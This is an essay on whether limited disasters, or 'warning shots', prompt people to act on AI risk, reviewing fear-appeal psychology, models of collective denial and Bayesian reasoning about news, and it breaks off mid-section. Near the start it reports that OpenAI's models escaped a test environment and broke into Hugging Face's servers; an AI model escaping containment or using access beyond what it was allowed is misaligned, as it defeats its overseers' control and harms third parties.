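# Warning Events and Denial: Whether a Shock Can Move People to Act on a Risk

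## The claim that a warning can shock too little or too much

A warning event is a limited harm, or a near miss, that gives evidence of a larger danger, such as a small kitchen fire or a bad blood test in someone who feels well. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call this a "warning shot", and many expect a lesser accident to alert governments and the public before AI systems cause a catastrophe. Whether people would respond as hoped depends on psychology and politics, which researchers had studied for decades before anyone asked the question about AI.

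Holly Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, disputed that expectation, arguing that such an event moves only people who already know how to read it. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. In a comment on her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trevor Buteau argued that a warning also has to shock people, as a bullet passing close to the ear does. An event that "makes too much sense" surprises nobody, so people may learn little from it. But if the event shocks them too much, they slip into denial, because the brain will not accept that something so extreme is happening ("this can't be real!"). Buteau concluded that a well-calibrated warning is hard to get and that nobody should count on one.

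He offered no evidence, which is reasonable in a forum comment, but the idea is worth testing. Many people find it obvious, and psychologists proposed a similar idea in the 1950s. According to this too-much-fear hypothesis, persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls.

The phrase "warning shot" now appears in newspapers. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quoted Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the danger of extinction from AI, who called the break-in a warning shot "to not make them smarter". The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that OpenAI had come to use the phrase too,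 and asked how far the incident supports the claim that AI systems may become difficult to control.

### What the terms mean

Papers define "warning shot" differently. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly acts against its makers' intentions without causing a catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also includes harm that people do with AI, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. The wider definition is more useful here, as long as it doesn't require success. People can ignore an event that gives excellent evidence, and if an event had to prompt a response to count as a warning shot, warnings would work by definition.

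*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* begins with a personal example. The writer, then in their early twenties and living in Rome, ate pizza several times a week despite knowing it was unhealthy. When a routine blood test at work showed triglycerides (a fat in the blood) well into the high range, the writer changed habits almost at once. The essay attributes the change to feeling, arguing that the writer had learned nothing new and that the results only made the future seem real. But the writer had previously known only that such a diet harms people in general, and learned from the test that it was already affecting their own body.

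Psychologists use "susceptibility" to mean how likely a harm is to strike the person addressed, and "severity" to mean how bad the harm would be. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) illustrates both with messages from an older study of breast cancer. One message stated that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease. Another gave the same figure but raised susceptibility by adding that the reader ran that risk too. To raise severity, a message stressed that many women die of breast cancer, while a milder version pointed out that a number of cases are curable when doctors find them early.

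Efficacy is the belief that one can do something about the danger. Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a tenant at night. She has to believe that leaving the building will save her (response efficacy) and that she can get down the stairs (self-efficacy). If she lacks either belief, the alarm frightens her, but she sees no way to escape.

Denial means rejecting or playing down evidence of a danger because believing it would be painful, not because the evidence is weak. A tenant who sees smoke coming under her door and tells herself it must be a neighbour's cooking, because the alternative is unbearable, is in denial. She is not in denial if she ignores an alarm that has gone off over burnt toast every Sunday for a year and she smells nothing. She may be wrong, even fatally, but she has weighed the evidence she had. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*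 describes a more ordinary case, in which drivers who feel unable to stop texting may reduce their fear instead of the danger by coming to believe that they can text and drive safely.

People can also keep a danger out of mind without disputing it, which researchers call defensive avoidance. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach described it in 1953 as failing to recall the frightening message, losing interest in the topic, or denying or minimising the threat. The last of these overlaps with denial, and studies do not always separate avoidance from denial.

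### Four reasons for doing nothing

Someone who does nothing after a warning may be in denial, but at least three other explanations are often better. The person may be ignorant of the risk because the warning never arrived or arrived without the part that mattered. They may have understood the warning but honestly disagreed with it because they judged the evidence weak. Or they may be helpless, believing the warning but not knowing what to do or lacking the means to do it.

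The floods that struck western Germany in July 2021 killed 189 people across the country. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, analysed an online survey of 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit states. Although forecasters had seen the weather system coming several days ahead, 35 per cent of respondents in North Rhine-Westphalia and 29 per cent in Rhineland-Palatinate reported receiving no warning.

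Few people who received a warning disbelieved it. When asked to rate its credibility on a six-point scale, about 9 per cent chose the bottom two points and 48 per cent the top two. Yet 85 per cent of those warned did not expect very severe flooding, and 46 per cent did not know how to protect themselves. The advice they were given helps explain this. One regional newspaper suggested that people living along small rivers watch the situation and possibly take precautions, but did not name any. Another recommended closing doors and windows and moving things in the cellar to higher shelves. People also had reasonable grounds for doubt, because parts of the region had received warnings of heavy rain the week before and no serious flood had followed.

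Not all of the 9 per cent were in denial, because some will have had reasons for their disbelief. But some people who found the warning credible and still expected a wet street rather than a torrent may also have been in denial. The survey cannot distinguish residents who played down the danger because it frightened them from those misled by a vague bulletin. It is also limited because Thieken and colleagues recruited largely through Facebook, reached very few people over eighty, and asked about beliefs after the event. Few respondents reported doing nothing, and many took measures that the high water overwhelmed. Even allowing for the survey's limits, outright disbelief looks like a small part of what went wrong, well behind missing warnings and underestimation of the danger.

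The distinction matters because Buteau's claim is only about denial. If the public ignores a frightening AI incident because the reports were confusing, or because no one proposed anything voters could do, the incident did not shock people too much. A clearer report or a practical proposal might have worked, and toning the news down would have been a mistake. Showing that denial is the cause requires keeping the evidence equally strong while making the conclusion more painful, and finding that rejection rises with the pain. An experimenter can sometimes arrange this, but an advocate watching the public ignore a warning cannot, and is likely to label as denial what the other side would call disagreement.

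The word "shocking" raises the same difficulty. An event can shock because it is horrible or because it is improbable, and Buteau's comment does not distinguish between the two. Someone who answers "this can't be real" because the news is wildly improbable may be reasoning well, since extraordinary reports are often false, but someone who gives the same answer because the news is horrible is in denial.

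### Three questions inside the claim

The claim runs together three things that could be true or false independently:

1. Does more shock produce more response?
2. Does extreme shock produce rejection?
3. Can anyone rely on a single event to bring about the right action?

The least controversial part of the claim is that more shock brings more response, at least when the shock is small. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* requires an event to be sudden and unexpected, so that people do not get used to the danger gradually, which amounts to Buteau's lower limit. Its list of conditions includes no upper limit. The post does raise the concern that a severe pandemic could be too big an event, but because a society struggling to cope would have little capacity left for governing AI, not because of disbelief. The best evidence on how response changes with the size of the shock comes from experiments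 that give similar people messages of different strength, and from surveys that compare people hit lightly by real disasters with people hit hard.

Response and rejection can rise together, so whether extreme shock produces rejection is a separate question. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled earlier experiments on fear appeals (messages that describe a danger in order to persuade people to take a recommended action). They concluded that such appeals prompt both acceptance of the message and defensive avoidance. In an invented example, a mild message persuades 20 people in a hundred and drives 5 away, while a harsh one persuades 35 and drives 15 away. The harsh message triples rejection but still has the larger net gain, 20 people against 15. A warning is *too* shocking in Buteau's sense only if the added shock drives away more people than it persuades.

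Only some experiments can detect such a turning point. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that a study needs at least three levels of fear, because what one research team calls moderate may count as low for another. With only two levels, researchers can learn which worked better, but not whether the effect rises and then falls. Laboratory studies also use leaflets and films, and no ethics committee would let them frighten people as much as a real catastrophe does. Evidence on extreme fear therefore has to come from patients who receive grave diagnoses and from people caught in fires, floods and attacks. These people were not randomly assigned to their experiences, so comparisons between them are less reliable.

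Neither kind of study can establish whether an event will bring about the *right* action. Individuals may believe a warning and act on it while their government does nothing, or does something unhelpful. That question needs separate study by political scientists and historians who trace what followed particular disasters, as the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 shows. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, most Americans were vaguely aware of Soviet weapons advances before the launch but had not taken them seriously. In its first full year the National Science Foundation had received $3.5 million, about a tenth of what its chief advocate had proposed. By 1959 its annual budget was triple its level before Sputnik, and Congress had put billions into education. Hardly anyone denied the event, and the response was large and quick, but it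 took the form of a race with the Soviet Union. An AI accident may likewise fail to bring restraint, since a frightened country may decide that the remedy is to build faster than its rival.

### A message, an experience and the news

Most experiments use messages, but Buteau had an event in mind. A finding about one may not hold for the other, and news coverage differs from both.

The designer of a message decides how frightening to make it and usually includes a recommended action. But a frightening text may not frighten its readers. Of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, only 71 measured fear directly, while the rest varied what the message depicted. A finding that "high fear" works or fails is therefore mostly about strong wording and pictures, and the audience may have been fairly calm.

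Experience changes how much weight people give to rare dangers. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, reviewed experiments in which people chose between gambles. Some participants read the exact odds and payoffs, while others learned what each gamble paid by clicking two unmarked buttons on a screen. Those who read the odds behaved as if rare outcomes counted for more than their probability warranted, and those who clicked behaved as if rare outcomes counted for less.

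Small samples account for part of this gap. Participants who could explore before choosing typically made between 11 and 19 draws, and an outcome with a one-in-twenty chance fails to appear in fifteen draws about 46 per cent of the time. But the gap also appeared when people played a hundred rounds and saw after each one what both buttons would have paid, and researchers disagree about the other causes. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev sums up the attitude that experience produces as "it won't happen to me."

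So a household that reads about a rare flood may worry more than it should, and a household that has had twenty dry years beside the same river will probably worry less. Neither is necessarily in denial. The gambles were for small sums and frightened nobody, so they are evidence of how people weigh a danger before it strikes, but not of much about terror. Living through a flood has a different effect from either reading about one or going years without one. In the German survey, people who had been through earlier floods felt better informed about how to protect themselves, and more so with each flood. A message can also make people feel able to protect themselves, but flood survivors have already had practice.

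News can badly upset people who are mostly safe from the events it reports. Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024), in *It matters what you see*, describe their survey of 4,675 Americans after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Following the coverage for six or more hours a day in the week afterwards predicted acute stress more strongly than having been at the scene. This correlation may arise because anxious people seek out more coverage, although Holman and colleagues adjusted for earlier mental illness in studies of this kind. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, a study of the same attack, instead reports less distress in periods with more coverage of the marathon, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The first study measured each person's hours of viewing and the second measured the volume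 of coverage in a given period, so neither result refutes the other, but they make it hard to maintain that more news simply means more shock.

Experiments do little to settle this. Holman and colleagues point out that most experiments on violent images use fictional ones, which viewers can distance themselves from because they know that nobody was hurt. Distress is also not the same as belief or action, since a person can watch violent images for six hours and sleep badly without changing what they believe or do.

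Denial is also easier in some of these settings than in others. Someone standing in a flooded cellar cannot doubt the flood, but can still deny that it will happen again. A television viewer can also doubt the pictures, the reporter, or whoever explained the cause. Almost everyone who knows of the break-in at Hugging Face learned of it only from the news.

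## Why people might deny a danger they have been shown

Buteau supposed that denial sets in once a shock passes a certain size. Psychologists have argued over that idea since the 1950s. In most of their later theories, the size of the shock matters less, and whether a frightened person faces a danger or denies it depends largely on whether anything seems worth doing about it. Economists reached a similar answer by treating denial as a belief that people choose because the truth is too unpleasant to live with.

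### Janis: too much fear

Early researchers thought of fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that people act to end. In *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau (1984) set out two opposite predictions that followed from this view. More fear should make a message more persuasive if people end their fear by taking its advice, but less persuasive if they end it by ignoring the message.

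The psychologist Irving Janis combined the two. In 1968 he and Howard Leventhal argued that people who feel little fear dismiss a warning with "blanket reassurances". In their account, moderately frightened people are watchful but still open to reassurance, and will accept any plausible precaution. Intensely frightened people are preoccupied with the threat, and defend themselves by denying it, detaching themselves from it or finding reasons to think it minor. Persuasion therefore rises and then falls as fear increases, forming an upside-down U. For a very large shock, Janis predicts the same thing as Buteau.

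Other psychologists reached the same curve by different reasoning. Higbee suggested in 1970 that a more frightening message makes the harm seem worse but also less likely, until the audience no longer expects it to happen. This explanation is the closest to "this can't be real", and it need not involve denial.

Janis's curve is hard to test because its peak can move. He and Leventhal held that the best level of fear depends on the message, the situation and the personality of the audience. A defender of the theory can therefore say that a harsh leaflet went past the peak if it fails, or that the peak lies further on if it succeeds. Researchers can test the theory only if they specify in advance where the peak lies.

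The remedy matters even in Janis's account. Demirtaş-Madran (2021), in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, explains that people find taking the recommended step rewarding if they expect it to relieve their fear. If they think it is useless, they are likely to ignore the frightening outcome or reject the message. A remedy that seems useless can thus lead to the same rejection that Janis attributed to too much fear.

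### Leventhal: two responses at once

In 1970 Leventhal distinguished danger control, in which frightened people look for ways to avert the harm, from fear control, in which they try to relieve the fear itself. A man who finds a lump on his neck may call his doctor, distract himself with a drink and television, or do both. Because the two processes run in parallel, the same warning can prompt both useful action and avoidance.

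Leventhal expected persuasion to generally increase with fear. But in 1974 Sternthal and Craig used his two processes, fear control and danger control, to predict that persuasion would rise with fear and then fall. They assumed that strong fear control eventually disrupts danger control. Leventhal's explanation allows both predictions because he did not specify what triggers each process or how strongly. Boster and Mongeau conclude that the explanation is compatible with every possible result and therefore untestable. It makes no definite prediction about the effect of a very large shock.

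His distinction has still lasted, partly because it draws attention to what people can do as well as what they feel. *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) had reported an earlier experiment in which a specific plan got more people to have a tetanus injection. Some fear was necessary, but raising it above that minimum made no difference.

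### Rogers: no fear without a use for it

In 1975 Ronald Rogers proposed a more precise theory in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. People who receive a warning judge how severe the harm would be, how likely it is if they do nothing, and how well the recommended response would work. Rogers multiplied these judgements together to get how motivated a person is to protect themselves.

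Suppose someone rates severity at 4, likelihood at 5 and efficacy at 5. Their motivation is the product, 100. Doubling severity to 8 doubles motivation to 200, but if efficacy is zero, motivation is zero however severe the harm. On this theory, a larger shock by itself never makes people less willing to act. It increases their motivation if they think the remedy works at all, and otherwise has no effect.

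People who fail to act because their remedy is worthless may not be in denial either. Of the reasons for inaction described earlier, helplessness is the one that Rogers's original theory best explains.

Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, expanded Rogers's protection motivation theory to include self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out the protective action. A modern version, which *When information security depends on font size* applies to computer security, also includes what people gain by carrying on as before and the expense and effort of protecting themselves. A homeowner who believes the flood map may still do nothing because a new sea wall costs too much.

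### Witte: the point where fear takes over

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, made fear central again in her extended parallel process model, which she proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). The model combines Leventhal's two responses with Rogers's judgements about threat and efficacy. Witte also specified when each response will dominate, which Leventhal had not done.

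*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two steps in how people respond to a warning. They first ask whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they think it isn't serious or won't affect them, they stop there. In 1988, American health and environmental officials urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the harm and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

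People who do feel threatened then consider whether they can do anything about it. The size of the threat determines how strongly they respond, but the kind of response depends on efficacy, their confidence in the remedy. They try to control the danger as long as that confidence outweighs the threat. Past what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or getting angry with whoever raised it.

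Her prediction for a very large shock therefore depends on the audience:

- People with high confidence in the remedy never reach the critical point, and they accept the warning more readily as the threat grows.
- People with very little confidence reach it almost at once, so even a modest threat leads to avoidance.
- People with moderate confidence respond better and better up to a point and then give up.

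Only people with moderate confidence behave as Buteau described. Because the threat matters only relative to the remedy, a better remedy could bring them out of denial even if the news were no less alarming.

In Witte's example from a questionnaire about AIDS, a person who scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy has a balance of −15, which predicts denial or avoidance. A person with the same threat score but 23 for efficacy has a balance of +1, which predicts protection.

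But this arithmetic cannot locate the critical point in practice. In her two pilot studies, Witte rescaled both scores to average zero across the participants. This makes the scores comparable, but it also means that roughly half of any audience will come out below zero, however frightened the audience is as a whole. Her two groups of students split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. The formula may identify which students are more prone to fear control than others, but not how large a shock would cause it. Witte described the results as preliminary.

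Witte also counts angry protest as a way of controlling fear, such as when people who live near a nuclear reactor lash out at those they hold responsible. This makes sense for sunburn, because getting angry at a leaflet doesn't protect your skin. But people who live near a reactor can't make it safe themselves, and protest may be their only control over the danger. People who hope an AI accident will lead voters to demand regulation are therefore hoping for a response that she might class as avoidance.

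Witte's own example from Europe supports the more generous reading. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European officials tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened. Another 43 per cent asked about prevention and the effects of radioactivity. Witte takes this as evidence that officials had played down the threat when people wanted to know what to do. People who ask such questions also do not seem to be in denial.

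Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two forms of the claim about efficacy. The weak form is that a frightening message persuades less if it offers no usable remedy, and the strong form is that such a message backfires. Buteau's fear of denial depends on something like the strong form, but the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled support only the weak one.

### Terror management theory: a threat to self-worth

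According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they calm themselves by shoring up their self-esteem. How they respond to a deadly danger then depends on whether the safe choice makes them feel better or worse about themselves.

Tannenbaum and colleagues draw three predictions from this. Mentioning death should make a message more effective if the message recommends something that raises self-esteem, such as a diet that improves body image. It should make a message less effective if the message asks people to give up something they take pride in, as when a doctor warns a keen sunbather about skin cancer. The effect of mentioning death should also be greater after a delay. The experiments they pooled supported none of these predictions, although 89 of the 248 studies mentioned death.

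The theory makes no general prediction about whether people will accept or deny a danger after a very large shock. An accident that killed many people might lead a nurse to volunteer and an engineer who had spent her career on the technology involved to defend it more fiercely. Both would be protecting their sense of worth. If so, toning down the news would help less than offering the engineer a way to respond that didn't condemn her life's work.

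### Denial as a choice of belief

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens treated belief as something people partly choose, using dangerous jobs as their example. According to a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, they argued that workers take a hazardous job because it pays well, but then find it uncomfortable to think that they have put themselves in danger. To relieve this discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, the workers persuade themselves that the job is safe, and then see no reason to buy safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens used the argument to justify safety laws.

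People form the comforting belief first, and it then makes them less likely to accept a remedy. So a good proposal that arrives a year after an accident may reach people who have already decided there was nothing to fix.

Some evidence suggests that workers know more about their risks than this story implies. In a study of 496 workers described by Econlib, an online economics library, workers were more likely to see their jobs as dangerous in industries where injuries were more common. In the safest industries, only 24 per cent did. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* reports similar results, and describes workers who take jobs without fully understanding the dangers, learn about them through experience and leave if the pay does not make up for the risk.

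This is evidence against the idea that workers in dangerous jobs generally convince themselves they are safe, but it doesn't rule out denial. If denial led every worker to underestimate their risk by a third, miners would still report more danger than clerks. People who can leave a dangerous job also have less reason to deceive themselves about it than people who feel stuck there.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows when denial might appeal to someone. Let *X* be the loss that a person expects from doing nothing. Protection costs *c* and removes a share *e* of the loss. A person who accepts the danger also suffers dread, which adds *k* times whatever loss they still expect. Accepting the danger and acting on it therefore costs

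*c* + (1 + *k*)(1 − *e*)*X*

A person who denies the danger takes no precautions and feels no dread beforehand, but later suffers the whole loss, for a total of *X*. If protection costs 1 and dread counts for as much as the loss itself (*k* = 1), the totals are as follows.

| Expected loss | Share removed by protection | Cost of accepting and acting | Cost of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 3 | 10 |
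| 100 | 90% | 21 | 100 |
| 10 | 30% | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 30% | 141 | 100 |

When the threat grows tenfold, the advantage of accepting the danger rises from 7 to 79 with the good remedy, while the advantage of denying it rises from 5 to 41 with the poor one. A larger threat strengthens the motive to accept if *e* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which here is one half, and strengthens the motive to deny if *e* is below it. People who feel dread more heavily therefore need a better remedy before a larger threat will strengthen their motive to accept the danger.

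The poor remedy is still worth using. Leaving dread aside, a person who accepts that the smaller danger is real and protects against it loses 8 in total (1 for protection and 7 in remaining losses), while a person who does nothing loses 10. Denial avoids dread worth 7 but adds 2 to these other losses. It can therefore do harm even when it feels like the better choice.

In the example, people also don't respond to a small enough threat, because even with the good remedy, losses below 1.25 are not worth the cost of protection. There is no upper limit as long as the remedy stays equally good. An inverted U appears only if the remedy works less well against larger dangers, which may be common. Sandbags might remove 90 per cent of the damage from a shallow flood and 30 per cent from a deep one. A householder who expects the shallow flood would then face it at a cost of 3, and one who expects the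 deep flood would prefer to deny it, because denial would cost 100 and facing it would cost 141. It would look to an observer as if the larger shock had overwhelmed people, but their response would have changed because sandbags are less useful against a deep flood.

Real people cannot simply choose to believe whatever would leave them best off. The example also assumes that denial removes all dread, which it rarely does.

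### How denial spreads

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, studied this kind of choice when people's fates depend on one another. In his model, everyone in a group sees the same news about a shared project. If the news is bad, each person can face it and stop contributing, or put it out of mind and keep contributing. Realists avoid wasted effort but live with gloomy expectations, while deniers enjoy hope until the results come in.

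Self-deception has a drawback in this model, because people may know that they tend to ignore bad news and so doubt their memories of good news. Suppose the news is good 80 per cent of the time, and a manager always remembers bad news as good. If she knows this about herself, remembering good news should leave her only 80 per cent confident that it was good. Her faulty memory protects her when the news is bad, but it also leaves her in some doubt when the news really is good.

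Bénabou's main finding is that people's motive to deny bad news depends on whether other people's denial helps or harms them. Helpful optimism, as when teammates keep trying in a match they will probably lose, makes the bad news easier to face. If other people's optimism does harm, it makes the truth worse and gives each person a stronger motive to deny it. Denial is then contagious, which Bénabou called the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

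In the earlier example, the loss is 10 and the remedy removes 90 per cent of it. If the neighbours accept the danger, a person who accepts it too bears a total burden of 3, and one who denies it bears 10. Now suppose the neighbours deny it, and their carelessness adds 20 to everyone's losses, which no individual precaution can prevent. The burden is then 30 for a denier but 43 for a realist, who also dreads the harm that the neighbours will do. So a person will accept or deny the danger as the neighbours do, even though the evidence and the remedy are the same.

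In Bénabou's model, denial spreads only because people wish to avoid an unpleasant truth. He designed the model to exclude more familiar explanations. Everyone receives the same news, so nobody is following people who might know better, the way investors copy one another. And one person's effort does not make another's more productive.

He also worked out when a group could settle into either realism or denial. Let *q* be the chance of good news, θ_H and θ_L the value of carrying on after good and bad news, and 1 − α the share of each person's results that depends on the others. If carrying on after bad news does harm, so that θ_L is negative, both outcomes are possible when

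(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The left side reflects the ordinary appeal of believing good news. The right side is the harm done by other people's delusions, which a denier doesn't have to think about. With *q* = 0.8, θ_H = 1 and θ_L = −2, the left side is 0.6. If half of each person's results depend on the others, the right side is 1, and the group can settle on either denial or realism, provided that its members care moderately about hope and dread. If only a fifth depend on the others, the right side falls to 0.4 and the group has only one stable outcome.

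Bénabou's model implies that people with few ways out should be especially prone to collective denial. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved their money before the company collapsed, although they could have done so at almost any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30 per cent of its stock on the bank's last day. These cases fit the model, but loyalty, inertia or ignorance of the danger could also explain them. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such self-deception across a whole firm or market, and he relied largely on case studies and official inquiries.

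In the model, a very large shock can either end a group's denial or cause it. Worse news makes a wrong decision more harmful, which favours realism. But it also means that other people's denial does more damage, which gives each person a stronger motive to deny the danger. If the members' fates are loosely connected, the news tends to make them more realistic. If their fates are closely tied, or they were very optimistic to begin with, it can push a group that had been realistic into denial.

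Leaders have more influence than workers in this model. A worker may lose his job if his managers ignore bad news, whereas the managers lose little if he ignores it and works harder than the facts justify. Their denial therefore gives him a reason to deny the news too, while his denial gives them almost no reason to do so. Under some conditions, whether workers face the facts depends on whether their manager does. If public life works the same way, what presidents and chief executives do in the first days after an accident may affect people's beliefs about the danger more than how frightening the accident was.

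Repeating the facts to a group in denial may not help. Once people have committed to a project, reminding them of the bad news only makes them miserable, and they may refuse to listen or punish the messenger. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He recommends protecting whistle-blowers and a free press before there is any bad news to deny. If people know the truth will probably come out anyway, they have less reason to deny it in the first place.

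People can also deny that anything would help. In an earlier version of the paper, Bénabou noted that his model covers fatalism and collective resignation as well as false optimism. A resigned public may accept that a danger is real and still avoid evidence that it could be averted.

### How to tell denial from other inaction

All of these theories become useless if every failure to act counts as denial, because nothing the public did could then prove them wrong.

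Researchers can mistake reasonable doubt for denial because of how they measure denial. Witte asked students whether an AIDS leaflet was "distorted", "overblown", "exaggerated", "boring" or "overstated", and treated agreement as a sign of minimising the threat. But a student with good reason to think the leaflet exaggerated would give the same answers. To measure avoidance, she asked students whether their first instinct was to want to protect themselves from AIDS. That is close to asking whether they intended to use condoms, and she counted that intention as accepting the message. The similarity between these questions may therefore explain part of the opposition she found between acceptance and avoidance.

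Witte recognised that people who are avoiding a threat may not know they are doing so, which means a researcher can only infer avoidance from what they report. She checked her measures by asking participants to list their thoughts and by testing their memory of the message. Other kinds of evidence would be more convincing.

One sign that people deny a danger to avoid dread is that they refuse free and useful information. Someone who wanted only to be right would have no reason to turn down a free test result, since they could always ignore it. Refusal is weak evidence if the result would change nothing, or if an employer or insurer might use it against them. Paying not to know is stronger evidence. Bénabou describes two sets of experiments in which participants repeatedly received information about how their intelligence ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little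 after bad news, and a significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. Neither the bias nor the avoidance appeared when the researchers assigned the ranks at random, so the participants could evidently handle the statistics and had trouble only when a low rank reflected on them.

People's beliefs can also follow their interests. In an experiment by Mayraz that Bénabou cites, participants became either buyers or sellers at some future price. They earned money for predicting the price accurately, but their predictions still varied with whether a high or low price would benefit them, even though their role gave them no information about the price. In real disputes, the effects of interest and knowledge are seldom so easy to separate, because people with a stake in an industry often know more about it too.

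A more direct test, based on the theories of Witte and the economists, would vary the remedy and keep the evidence the same. Researchers could give two groups of residents the same report that a chemical may have contaminated their water, offer one group a filter that removes 90 per cent of it and the other a filter that removes 30 per cent, and then ask everyone how likely it is that the water is contaminated. The quality of the filter has no bearing on whether the water is contaminated, so if the group with the poor filter thinks contamination less likely, its members are probably denying a danger they cannot fix. If both groups give the same estimate but fewer people with the poor filter install it, Rogers's explanation is more likely: they believe the report but don't think the filter is worth the trouble.

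Residents might reasonably think that officials would hand out good filters only if the danger were real, so a better filter would be evidence of danger. The researchers would have to prevent this inference, which they could do by drawing lots for the filters in front of everyone. Asking people to bet on the laboratory result would help to separate what they believe from what they merely say, but high enough stakes might remove the denial that the researchers want to study.

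A test like this can show that denial lowered the average estimate in one group, but not which residents were in denial, because some who doubted the report would have doubted it whichever filter they had drawn.

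## What a reasonable observer can learn from one event

A resident who doubts the report about her water may be in denial, or she may have good reason to think the report is wrong. Telling which requires knowing how much the report should have changed her mind. Probability theory provides a standard, under which people can often accept alarming news in full and reasonably change their minds very little.

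### How far an event should change a belief

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, where a belief of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. For the belief that some technology is dangerous, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the technology is dangerous ÷ probability of the event if it is safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a certain kind of accident has a probability of 0.3 in any year if the technology is dangerous, and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 3. An observer who thought danger as likely as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. After an accident, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. An observer who started at 2 per cent has odds of 1 to 49, which become 3 to 49, or about 6 per cent.

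Both observers gave the accident exactly the same weight, and they disagree now because they disagreed before it. The first may well think the second is in denial, since the second has just seen an accident and is still 94 per cent sure that all is well. Bayes' rule cannot be used to judge whether 2 per cent was a sensible place for the second observer to start, and he may have got there by years of wishful thinking, but his response to the accident is no evidence of that.

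If the accident was equally likely under both views of the technology, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. To that extent, Buteau is right that people learn little from an event that "makes too much sense". But an extremely shocking event can also have a likelihood ratio of 1. If a meteorite hit a chemical plant, the deaths would horrify everyone, but they would learn nothing about how well the company ran the plant, because meteorites are equally unlikely to hit well-run and badly run plants.

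Whether someone should take a precaution depends on its cost and the size of the possible loss, as well as on the probability of that loss. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking at any probability above 1 per cent. The sceptic in the example put the probability at 2 per cent before the event, so he should have taken the precaution then.

### When the news is probably false

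Both observers knew that the accident had happened. Most people hear of an accident through a report, and reports can be false.

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. A news outlet is certain to report the event if it happens, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it by mistake if it doesn't. Over ten million occasions, the event happens 1,000 times and produces 1,000 true reports. On the other 9,999,000 occasions, the outlet runs 9,999 false reports. Someone who reads one report should therefore give the event a probability of about 9 per cent, even though the outlet is wrong on only about one occasion in a thousand.

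David Hume made the same comparison in his 1748 essay on miracles. He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Here a false report is ten times as likely as the event, so the reader should stay doubtful. A rare accident, unlike Hume's miracles, does not break the laws of nature, but a reader can weigh a report of one in the same way.

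A second report, if it is independent, should raise belief to about 99 per cent. A second outlet would make the same mistake in only about ten of the 9,999 false reports, which leaves 1,000 true cases and ten false ones. If there is an even chance that the second outlet copied the first, belief should rise only to about 17 per cent. For the same reason, fifty headlines based on one press release add little evidence beyond the release itself.

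This kind of doubt can produce the pattern that Buteau attributed to denial, even when nobody is frightened. Larger disasters are usually rarer, but outlets may be about as likely to get a large story wrong as a small one. With the same error rate, a reasonable observer should give a single report a 50 per cent chance of being true if the event is 1 in 1,000, 9 per cent if it is 1 in 10,000, and about 0.1 per cent if it is one in a million. So the worse the news, the fewer people should believe it on the first morning.

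A reasonable observer may also doubt the source of the news. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro consider a reader who does not know how good a news source is. She will reasonably think better of it when it reports what she already expected. Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all outlets are careful and report an event falsely 1 time in 10,000, while the other half are careless and report it falsely 1 time in 100. A reader who gives the event a probability of 1 in 10,000 sees an outlet report it. She should now be 98 per cent sure that the outlet is careless, and only 2 per cent sure that the event happened. If she had given the event a probability of 1 in 2, she would barely change her opinion of the outlet.

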